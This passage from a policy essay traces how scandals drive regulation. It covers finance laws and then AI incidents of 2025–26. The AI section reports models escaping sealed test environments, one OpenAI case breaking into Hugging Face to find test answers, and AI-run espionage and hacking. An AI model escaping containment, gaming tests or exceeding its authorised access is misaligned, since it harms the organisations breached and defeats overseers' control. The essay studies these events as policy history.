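Lawsuits are also the best answer to the complaint that leaked documents are selective. Haugen chose what to copy, and journalists chose what to print. In a lawsuit, the plaintiffs can demand the rest of the documents, and the company can present the documents and witnesses it thinks provide the proper context. Meta's executives had that chance in Los Angeles, and most of the jurors still found against the company. But a jury's finding about one woman does not settle whether Instagram harms teenagers in general. DuPont's opponents overcame that difficulty only because both sides had agreed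 to accept whatever the epidemiologists found.

Companies could also respond to these cases by doing less research into the harm their products might cause. Facebook got into trouble partly because its surveys of how teenagers felt were leaked, and a company can avoid that risk by not doing such surveys. The Digital Services Act and the 1962 drug law address this by requiring companies to produce evidence.

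## Financial scandals: fast laws, and how they were worn down

Finance shows most clearly what an industry does after a policy window closes. Congress has passed major laws after several crashes, and most of the regulated companies survived and kept lobbying. Two of those laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, are old enough that we can see which parts lasted.

### A stalled bill and a second scandal

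Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, collapsed in late 2001 after investors learned that it had hidden debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning millions from Enron as a consultant. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, the Yale law professor Romano (2005) traces Congress's response as part of an argument against the law it passed.

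The House approved a Republican bill on 24 April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. The bill, which the accounting profession supported, left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, to design most of a new auditing regulator. In the Senate, where Democrats had a majority of one, Paul Sarbanes of Maryland wanted stricter rules. Republicans on his committee proposed more than a hundred amendments, most of them from Phil Gramm of Texas. Sarbanes won over Mike Enzi, the Senate's only certified public accountant, by letting accountants hold up to two seats on the new regulator's board, and the committee then approved the bill 17–4. Even so, the majority leader hoped for a vote after the August recess at best, and opponents were saying that the pressure for reform created by Enron had passed.

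On 26 June news broke that WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, had inflated its profits by recording $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. The majority leader moved the vote up to July and predicted 80 votes in favour. The Senate passed the bill on 15 July, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). WorldCom filed for bankruptcy the following weekend. On 25 July the House approved the final text 423–3 and the Senate approved it 99–0, as ProPublica's *H.R.3763* records. President Bush signed it on 30 July, 34 days after the WorldCom story broke.

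The arguments about auditing had not changed between May and July, but opposing the bill had become politically riskier. The S&P 500 share index had lost more than a third of its value in a year and hit its low on 23 July. In the first seven months of 2002, 77 per cent of the business stories on the main television networks' evening news were about corporate scandals, compared with 11 per cent a year earlier. An election was due in November, and Republicans feared looking soft on corporate crime. Business was also divided. The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, backed the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce opposed it because its smaller members would find it harder to comply.

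Senate Republicans had voted to hurry the bill along because they expected to soften it in negotiations with the House. By the time those negotiations began, WorldCom was bankrupt, and they accepted something very close to the Senate's text. The timing of the WorldCom scandal was also lucky for Sarbanes, because his committee had finished its work only shortly before. If the scandal had broken in January, the Senate would have had no bill ready to pass.

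### Dodd-Frank and the Goldman Sachs hearing

The crisis of 2008 was far larger. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, and the government rescued the insurer AIG and most of the big banks with public money. Yet in April 2010 Republicans were holding up the Senate's reform bill to win concessions, using the filibuster, which takes 60 votes to overcome.

On 27 April Senator Carl Levin questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs for eleven hours, reading out internal emails in which employees called investments the bank was selling "crap". The filibuster collapsed almost overnight, according to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of Culpepper and Lee's book. Culpepper and Lee argue that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, and write that "What changed was the political cost to Republicans of opposing the bill." The timing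 fits, but the hearing was not the only pressure on Republicans, because the SEC had sued Goldman for fraud eleven days earlier.

The House passed the final Dodd-Frank bill 237–192 and the Senate 60–39, with hardly any Republican votes, and President Obama signed it in July 2010. Sarbanes-Oxley had also needed a second scandal, but by the end both parties wanted credit for it, whereas Republicans were committed to undoing parts of Dodd-Frank from the start.

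### Coffee's sine curve

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, by the Columbia law professor Coffee (2012), predicted what would happen next. Coffee builds on Olson's argument and calls the pattern the "regulatory sine curve", after the wave that rises and falls regularly.

The curve starts in ordinary times, when investors are dispersed and the financial industry gets most of what it wants. Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, have less support than most, and Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan". Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors, but they may side with the banks on this subject because tighter lending can cost jobs.

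A crash angers so many people that a politician can gain by organising them, and Congress passes a law that the industry would normally have blocked. Then the anger subsides, while the industry still has as much at stake. Agencies write weaker rules than the law allows, or never finish writing them. Enforcement slackens, sometimes because the enforcers have less money. Finally, Congress amends the law itself.

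Six years later, Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, followed the main parts of Dodd-Frank along this path.

| What Dodd-Frank did | What had happened by mid-2018 |
|---|---|
| Told regulators to curb bonuses that reward excessive risk | Regulators never adopted a rule |
| Barred banks from trading on their own account (the Volcker rule) | Congress exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets, and regulators proposed wider exemptions for the rest |
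| Created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Congress overturned its policy on car loans |
| Let the SEC help shareholders nominate directors | An appeals court struck down the SEC's rule in 2011 |
| Put banks with over $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision | Congress raised the line to $250 billion |

The bonus rule is his strongest example. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses, with 124 people getting more than $3 million each. A banker paid that way gains by closing a bad deal this year even if the bank fails the next. Regulators' draft rules would have made top executives at the largest banks wait four years for 60 per cent of their incentive pay. The banks objected to covering traders, who might leave for hedge funds, and wanted each bank's own board to decide which employees could cause a serious loss. The 2011 draft largely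 conceded that point, but regulators never adopted it. They circulated a new version in 2016, and the Trump administration shelved the project, so the industry never had to ask Congress for a repeal.

Congress can also weaken a regulator by cutting its budget. The founders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to protect it from this by letting it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so that Congress would not have to vote on its funding every year. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw by almost half.

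Congress first trimmed the law itself in December 2014, when a year-end spending act repealed most of a rule that would have moved some derivatives trading out of federally insured banks. It made a much broader change in 2018, raising the $50 billion line to $250 billion with support from both parties, by 67–31 in the Senate and 258–159 in the House. Coffee agrees that $50 billion had probably been too low, but he thought $250 billion might be too high because Countrywide Financial would have fallen between the two. Countrywide was the largest American lender to home buyers with poor credit and one of the worst offenders before 2008. The 2018 law let the Fed apply the stricter rules to banks with over $100 billion, but Coffee expected the Fed to use that power sparingly.

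### Why the retreat was so quick

Laws that followed the crash of 1929 survived largely intact for about fifty years. Coffee estimates that Dodd-Frank had "a few years" at most. He blames the law's subject matter as much as the lobbyists. After 1929 the public had clear villains, and the remedies targeted them. In 2008 the public mainly hated bailouts, and rules about how much capital a bank must hold did little to rouse them. Cheap credit is also popular with voters of both parties, so banks could argue that looser rules would help people get mortgages. In Culpepper's terms, bank capital became quiet politics again almost as soon as the bailouts ended.

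European governments acted more slowly than the United States after 2008 and, Coffee argues, did less, but ten years later they had undone far less of what they did. No single election can change who runs the European Union, whereas in Washington one party can take control and reverse its predecessor's work.

Coffee's sine curve exaggerates how far rules are worn down. A sine wave returns to where it started, but Coffee himself says that the rules left in 2018 were clearly better than those before Dodd-Frank. His earliest example, the Bubble Act, is also odd. Parliament passed it in 1720, the year shares in the South Sea Company crashed, and banned forming a joint-stock company without a royal charter. The act appears to punish the industry, but as Coffee notes, the South Sea Company supported it to keep out competitors.

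Some scholars reject the picture of an industry steadily taking back what it lost. *After Dodd-Frank*, a study of how regulators carried out the law, attributes the shape of regulation after the crisis mainly to a consensus on ideas very different from those that prevailed before it. Whether the reforms made banks safer is a separate and unsettled question. A 2020 post on the Oxford Faculty of Law's blog noted that one well-known estimate of global systemic risk was higher than in 2008. It also cited Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers, who found that the reforms had made no material difference to market measures of bank risk. If they are right, the industry's later victories may have harmed the public less than Coffee feared, because the original law achieved less than its supporters thought.

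### Silicon Valley Bank and the rules in 2026

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. It had bought long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. With about $209 billion in assets, it was in the size range for which the 2018 law had relaxed the rules. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold.

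The failure looked like the test Coffee had described, but officials disagreed about the result. In its own 2023 review, the Fed stressed the looser requirements and the heavier burden of proof its supervisors had to meet before taking strong action. In *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, Bowman (2026) announced the first results of an independent review she had been calling for since June 2023. These reviewers placed more weight on the Fed's own organisation, where supervisors were slow to act because nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. Each explanation suited the policy of the official who ordered the review.

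Both reviews found that supervisors acted too late. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, they knew about the bank's main risks at least nine months before it failed. They issued the bank 54 formal findings from 2019 on, none of them about those risks. That supports Bowman's view that supervisors were focused on the wrong things. But the 2018 law could still be partly to blame, because a bank that must pass stress tests and hold more cash depends less on supervisors' willingness to act.

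In a newspaper column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*, the finance professor Amit Seru attributed the delay to supervisors' incentives. He pointed out that a supervisor who acts and turns out to be wrong will face angry bankers and politicians, while one who waits may see the problem go away, or may have left the job before it does any damage. Kelsey faced the same choice over thalidomide, and her superiors backed her.

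Congress did not restore the old threshold. One reason may be that the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, which left few people with losses to complain about. Regulators turned to Basel III, the international standards for bank capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses). In 2023 they proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements by 16 per cent for the affected bank holding companies. After a fierce campaign by the banks, the Fed outlined a new version in 2024, with a 9 per cent rise for the largest banks.

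Neither version took effect. On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Fed would finish the rules shortly but gave no figure for the rise, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, has sued over the drafting, alleging that Bowman met secretly with the heads of large banks to influence it. Perera (2026) reported in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* that the Fed had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the rules are still pending. The court has not ruled on whether the allegation is true.

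Bowman also wants to adjust the fixed dollar limits in the Fed's own regulations every five years. She argues, correctly, that a fixed limit will eventually catch small banks that have grown no faster than the economy. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks hope for the same treatment of the size limits that trigger stricter capital rules. If the economy grew by 5 per cent a year in cash terms, a $250 billion limit tied to it would reach about $319 billion after five years. The industry would then not need to go back to Congress each time its banks outgrew the limit.

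### Romano's complaint

Coffee assumes that the laws Congress passes in a crisis are mostly worth keeping. Romano thinks they usually aren't, and if that's right, weakening them may benefit the public.

Romano's case rests on four parts of Sarbanes-Oxley. These barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, required audit committees to consist only of independent directors, made top executives certify the accounts, and banned company loans to executives. She reviewed the research and concluded that these measures would do little for investors. She also found that Congress had barely discussed three of them. The new regulator and the consulting ban got real attention in the Senate debate, but only 28 senators mentioned any of the other three measures, nearly all while listing the bill's contents.

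The loan ban is her most striking example. Sarbanes had asked six witnesses about loans to executives, and only one wanted to prohibit them. His committee chose to require disclosure instead. Three days after President Bush urged companies to stop making such loans, Senator Charles Schumer offered the ban as an amendment, and the Senate adopted it without debate or a recorded vote.

Romano argues that these were old proposals, and that the crisis gave their supporters a chance to pass them. As SEC chairman, Arthur Levitt tried to restrict consulting by auditors in 2000 but failed because both parties in Congress sided with the accountants. After Enron, the Democrats turned to him for advice. Romano admits that laws are usually made from old ideas, and she uses Kingdon's policy windows to explain how this one came about. But she objects that lawmakers adopted these mandates in response to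 a failure the mandates would not have prevented, when the opponents who might have pointed this out had lost their credibility. She proposes making the mandates defaults that companies could opt out of and adding safeguards to emergency legislation.

Others have extended the charge to Dodd-Frank. Davis (2015) reports that the law professor Stephen Bainbridge found no research to support its requirement that pay committees be fully independent. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano blamed the high cost of implementing the law on its political origins.

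Coffee replies that Congress and regulators soon fix the flaws in a crisis law, because the industry has a strong incentive to point them out. The history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports him. One clause led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls, which burdened small firms most. Regulators relaxed the requirement in 2006, and Congress exempted many younger companies in 2012. But his argument doesn't apply to the bonus rule, which has never taken effect, so nobody has been able to learn from experience whether it is flawed.

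Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Sarbanes-Oxley was unevenly drafted but thought it had improved how companies were run. He said there was not yet data to settle whether some provisions were worth their cost. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also answered Romano, and Coffee cites them for applying Olson's logic to corporate law.

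Much of Romano's evidence compares companies that had already chosen to follow a practice with companies that had not. Such comparisons can show whether independent directors improve the average company's results, but they are much less useful for studying fraud, because there are so few cases to compare.

Romano's alternative, normal legislative bargaining, is also less neutral than it sounds. She says it improves decisions by letting competing interests expose bad ideas. Levitt's proposal went through something like that process in 2000, and the accounting firms won while Arthur Andersen was still approving Enron's accounts. If ordinary politics favours whoever is best organised, the proposal's defeat is poor evidence of whether it was good or bad. Romano's case against the loan ban is stronger, because Congress already had a draft of a milder version and dropped it within days.

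### FTX

FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use billions of dollars of customers' money, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The scandal had a famous culprit and many victims, and a crypto bill was already before the Senate. But Bankman-Fried had lobbied for that bill, which probably made it harder to present as the remedy.

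Culpepper and Lee found that Americans disagreed about what the scandal meant. In a survey soon after the collapse, only 31 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans agreed that a lack of regulation had caused it. Bankman-Fried had been a prominent donor to Democrats, and Republicans tended to see the scandal as the work of one dishonest man. The gap was wider among people who had first heard the news from a partisan source. Of Democrats who first heard it from outlets such as MSNBC, 42 per cent blamed weak regulation, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans who first heard it from outlets such as Fox News. The outlets may not have caused all of that difference, because people with strong views tend to choose outlets that share them.

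Culpepper and Lee distinguish "hard" issues, which voters know they don't understand, from "easy" ones, on which they have already made up their minds. Financial regulation was a hard issue in 2010, so the Goldman emails could persuade people. Climate change had become an easy one by 2015, when reporters revealed that Exxon's scientists had understood global warming since the 1970s, and American climate policy did not change. People judged FTX by their general beliefs about business and government, even though most know little about crypto, which ought to have made it a promising subject for a scandal. *Prospect*'s reviewer suggests that corporate scandals may be losing their power altogether, since the best examples in their book are at least ten years old.

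Congress eventually passed a crypto law that the industry wanted. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 passed the Senate 68–30 and the House 308–122, after crypto companies had put well over $100 million into the 2024 elections. President Trump, whose family's crypto business had launched a stablecoin that spring, signed it. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, and the act requires their issuers to hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets for each one. This requirement protects holders, and the act also gives issuers a federal licence that makes their product easier to sell. The act would not have stopped FTX, an exchange that misused its customers' deposits. Banks were the main business opponents because they feared that savers would move their money into stablecoins, and they secured a ban on issuers paying interest.

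## AI incidents and scandals of 2025 and 2026, and what followed each

The AI incidents and scandals in this section occurred within about sixteen months, from August 2025 to December 2026. The same President and Congress held office throughout, so a change of government can't explain why some led to laws or resignations and others to almost nothing. The amount of damage doesn't explain it either, since the attack that exposed the most people's records drew one of the weakest responses.

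### Two attacks that changed little

The first of these attacks to become public was a spying campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to automate much of the work. Anthropic noticed the hackers in mid-September, believed they were working for the Chinese state, and disclosed the campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers went after about 30 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported 'AI-orchestrated cyber espionage' campaign using Claude* (2025). Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, puts Claude's share of the work at 80 to 90 per cent and notes that the story made front pages.

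Five days after the disclosure, Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, was considering adding a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The Senate had voted 99–1 that July to drop an earlier version from a budget bill. Congress passed the defence bill without the moratorium. President Trump instead signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from the states that had them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

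House leaders had already wanted the moratorium for months, so the order was not a response to the espionage, but the disclosure did not visibly slow them. The administration argued that the country needed a single set of rules to keep pace with China. News of Chinese hackers could support that argument as easily as it could support controls on AI companies. *Digital Spirits* found no stronger response in Congress than one hearing, which also covered quantum computing and cloud services.

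The second attack did far more damage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. The attacker took hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence. AI did about three quarters of the work, according to Digital Spirits. Security firms revealed the breach, and Anthropic never published a dedicated report on it, as it had on the espionage. Washington barely reacted, perhaps partly because few of the people harmed could vote in American elections.

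Officials also had earlier notice that a model might escape a company's own test environment. In April 2026 Anthropic reported, inside a 244-page technical document, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had done this and then posted on public web pages without being told to. On 1 July researchers at the security firm Sysdig described what they thought was the first ransomware operation that an AI system had run from start to finish, but it got little coverage outside specialist outlets. *Digital Spirits* gives one writer's view of what people ignored, and nobody seems to have measured the coverage systematically. Congress passed nothing in response to any of the four.

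### Children, chatbots and Grok

Politicians moved faster when voters could picture the victims. Reuters reported on 14 August 2025 that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage after the reporter asked about it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry the next day. By the end of the month, 44 attorneys general had written to the leading AI companies, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots.

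Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twelve days after the Reuters article. OpenAI denied responsibility, while Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia. These cases do not establish how often chatbots contribute to a death, a difficulty that also arose with the Instagram surveys. Parents could still testify about their own children, and did so before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

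California acted first. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Its sponsor had introduced the bill in January 2025, before Adam Raine's death and the leak at Meta, so those events can at most have helped it through its last stages. On the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Character.AI then voluntarily barred under-18s from open-ended conversations.

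In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, some of them covering chatbots. The families may have had a larger effect by helping to protect state child-safety laws from the industry's push to override state AI rules. When Trump signed his order against state AI laws that month, his adviser David Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone, as Lau and colleagues report. Many opponents of the moratorium had worried about overriding the states on child safety. The main federal bill on the most powerful AI models, introduced in July 2026, would also leave state rules protecting minors in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

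Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused the next scandal. Around the New Year of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit posted photographs to show the people in them nearly undressed. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of these pictures as public replies, so victims, journalists and ministers saw them at about the same time. Within roughly two weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations, and X had restricted the feature. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act later in January.

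The scandal probably led to the European Union's ban, though the EU was already amending its AI Act. The 2024 act contains a short list of forbidden uses, which did not include making sexualised images of real people. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly to give companies more time to comply, did not add such a ban. After January the European Parliament and the member states each added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The amended act came into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

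Campaigners had been asking for bans on "nudification" apps before the Grok scandal, and Britain had announced one in December 2025. The EU also had a bill in progress to which it could attach a ban. The industry wanted that bill because it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. AI companies lost the right to sell a product that few of them would defend, and they gained more than a year's delay on rules that would have cost them much more. Kefauver's 1962 drug bill was similar in that it kept the clause the public understood but lost the expensive one.

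The United States did less in response to Grok. The Senate voted unanimously in January to let victims sue the people who make such images. It had passed the same bill in 2024, but the House did not take it up. A federal law of May 2025 had already made it a crime to publish such images, so Congress had partly dealt with the problem before anyone used Grok this way.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

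Hugging Face, whose platform AI developers use to store and share models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of the usual restrictions reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

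Hugging Face said the models had reached a limited set of its internal datasets and several service credentials. It said it found no sign that they had altered anything it offers to the public (*Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

The break-in comes closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than the espionage or the Mexican breach did. It was sudden and unusual, it did modest harm but suggested that worse could happen, and most officials learned of OpenAI's part in it on the same day as everyone else. Anthropic then reviewed its records and disclosed three incidents in which its models had left test environments and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed a similar incident on 6 August.

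The first official responses were briefings and letters. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing, and a White House official said he was monitoring the situation, according to a report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. The same day fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and told OpenAI to preserve its records. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Hawley sent Altman 16 questions in September and announced an investigation. Republicans wrote many of these letters, although their President opposed regulating the industry.

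### A kill switch that may not cover the break-in

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), citing the break-in as an example of the danger. But the draft that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so they had written the bill before they could have known about it.

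The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that offer others an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the department found that such an incident had occurred, it could order a company to take measures up to a full shutdown. The company could appeal but would have to obey the order in the meantime, and the penalty for defying it would be up to $20 million a day.

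Covered incidents include a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, and a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Each must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they broke out, so the clause may exclude the event the sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another gap, since the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and the break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released.

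A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that a model inside another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide what it means. The duty to keep a working off switch would apply to a covered system whether or not an incident had happened.

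The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests so that they can fix it, and a company that had to report every such result to Homeland Security might test less. Facebook's surveys created a similar problem. Lieu and Moran could protect testing and still cover the Hugging Face case by excluding only tests that stay within their intended limits. As of late November, four months after the break-in exposed the flaw, the bill still had its original wording. After thalidomide, by contrast, the FDA drafted provisions aimed at that disaster before the bill passed.

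### Bills that were already moving

The main federal proposal also predates the break-in. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks and split it into separate bills. These changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June version (Capitol Releases).

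The part about the most dangerous systems became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill. It would require developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let outside reviewers assess their work. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

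The break-in gave the sponsors a better argument for a bill they had already written. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to go further by adding language on keeping models contained, and that he was seeking a committee vote in September.

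Several state laws were also advancing before July. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reported in June that the Illinois legislature had passed a safety bill for the most powerful models and that the White House had issued an order on AI security. Connecticut's governor had signed a broad AI law, although the industry had asked for a veto. A 2025 Senate bill, which Congress.wiki reproduces, would have had the Energy Department test advanced systems.

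Governor Newsom signed two more California laws in September 2026. One requires a state agency to designate, by 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Both bills predate the break-in, having been before the legislature since 2025. Neither includes the shutdown requirement that was in a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

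| Measure | Before Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Public draft since 4 June | In committee, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July | In committee, wording unchanged on tests |
| California laws on independent assessors and auditors | Before the legislature since 2025 | In force as statutes, with duties starting in 2028 and 2029 |
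| White House accord with AI companies | None | Signed in September, voluntary |
| House caucus on AI safety | None | 26 founding members |

Only two of the measures did not exist before July, and neither is binding. Some bills also failed. In February 2026 a Republican bill in Utah on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". The July incidents may have made such opposition harder to sustain, but no state had tested this by December.

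### From the September accord to the November caucus

Another immediate cause of much of September's activity was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who warned publicly that the race to build self-improving AI might kill everyone. LaCasse cites a Semafor report that his resignation was the main reason three senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill together. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. None of these events harmed anyone. Insiders were making claims about the future, and it is hard to say how seriously Congress would have taken those claims without the break-in two months earlier.

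The industry's position was unusual. On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices urging them to act. Olson's ten firms would not have done that. But companies can have good reasons to want a rule that binds their competitors, as Meta's settlement with the states showed, and a federal law may also replace stricter state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support state legislation too. CCIA, a trade group for many technology companies, still wanted one national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

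Trump was unmoved, calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush. The House did not vote on AI in the week left before its break for the midterm elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills from the Obernolte and Trahan package in July and that none had reached the floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

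Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies accepted internal and external auditors, but nothing in the accord is compulsory. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation, though Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Downs's account of how interest in a problem fades suggests that officials can use an agreement like this to say they have dealt with the matter while Congress is away.

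On 19 November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose founders cited the July break-in. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among its 26 founding members. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief Congress on the causes. Members would then depend less on the company concerned for an explanation.

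On the same day, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered. Under the new outline, the federal rules would be a minimum, and stricter state laws would survive. The outline would also require reports and audits when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. The dispute resembles the one that blocked an oil-spill law for fourteen years, in which the industry wanted federal law to override stricter state rules and the states' defenders wanted those rules to survive. By then Democrats had won both chambers for the coming Congress, so Trahan had less reason to compromise.

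Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the next Congress begins in January. In August he said that the continuing hacks made it urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), and in November his colleagues chose him for the fourth-ranking post in the Democratic leadership. On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the bill was still in committee, the AP found no clear consensus on the main ideas for a federal law, and no federal statute on frontier AI safety existed. Congress passed the 1962 drug law in less time, but the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months, so it is too early to conclude that the July break-in will not lead to a federal law.

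### Public opinion before and after July

To isolate the effect of the break-in, pollsters would have to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, and from 36 to 47 per cent among adults under 30. The wording of the question stayed the same each year. But most or all of the interviews must have taken place before the public knew about the break-in, because Semafor was reporting the 2026 results by 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure. Gallup's article does not give the interview dates.

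The rise therefore shows that opinion was already worsening before the summer, though it was also partly a return to an earlier level, since 40 per cent had given the same answer in 2023. Far more people worried about job losses. In 2026, 79 per cent thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73 per cent a year earlier.

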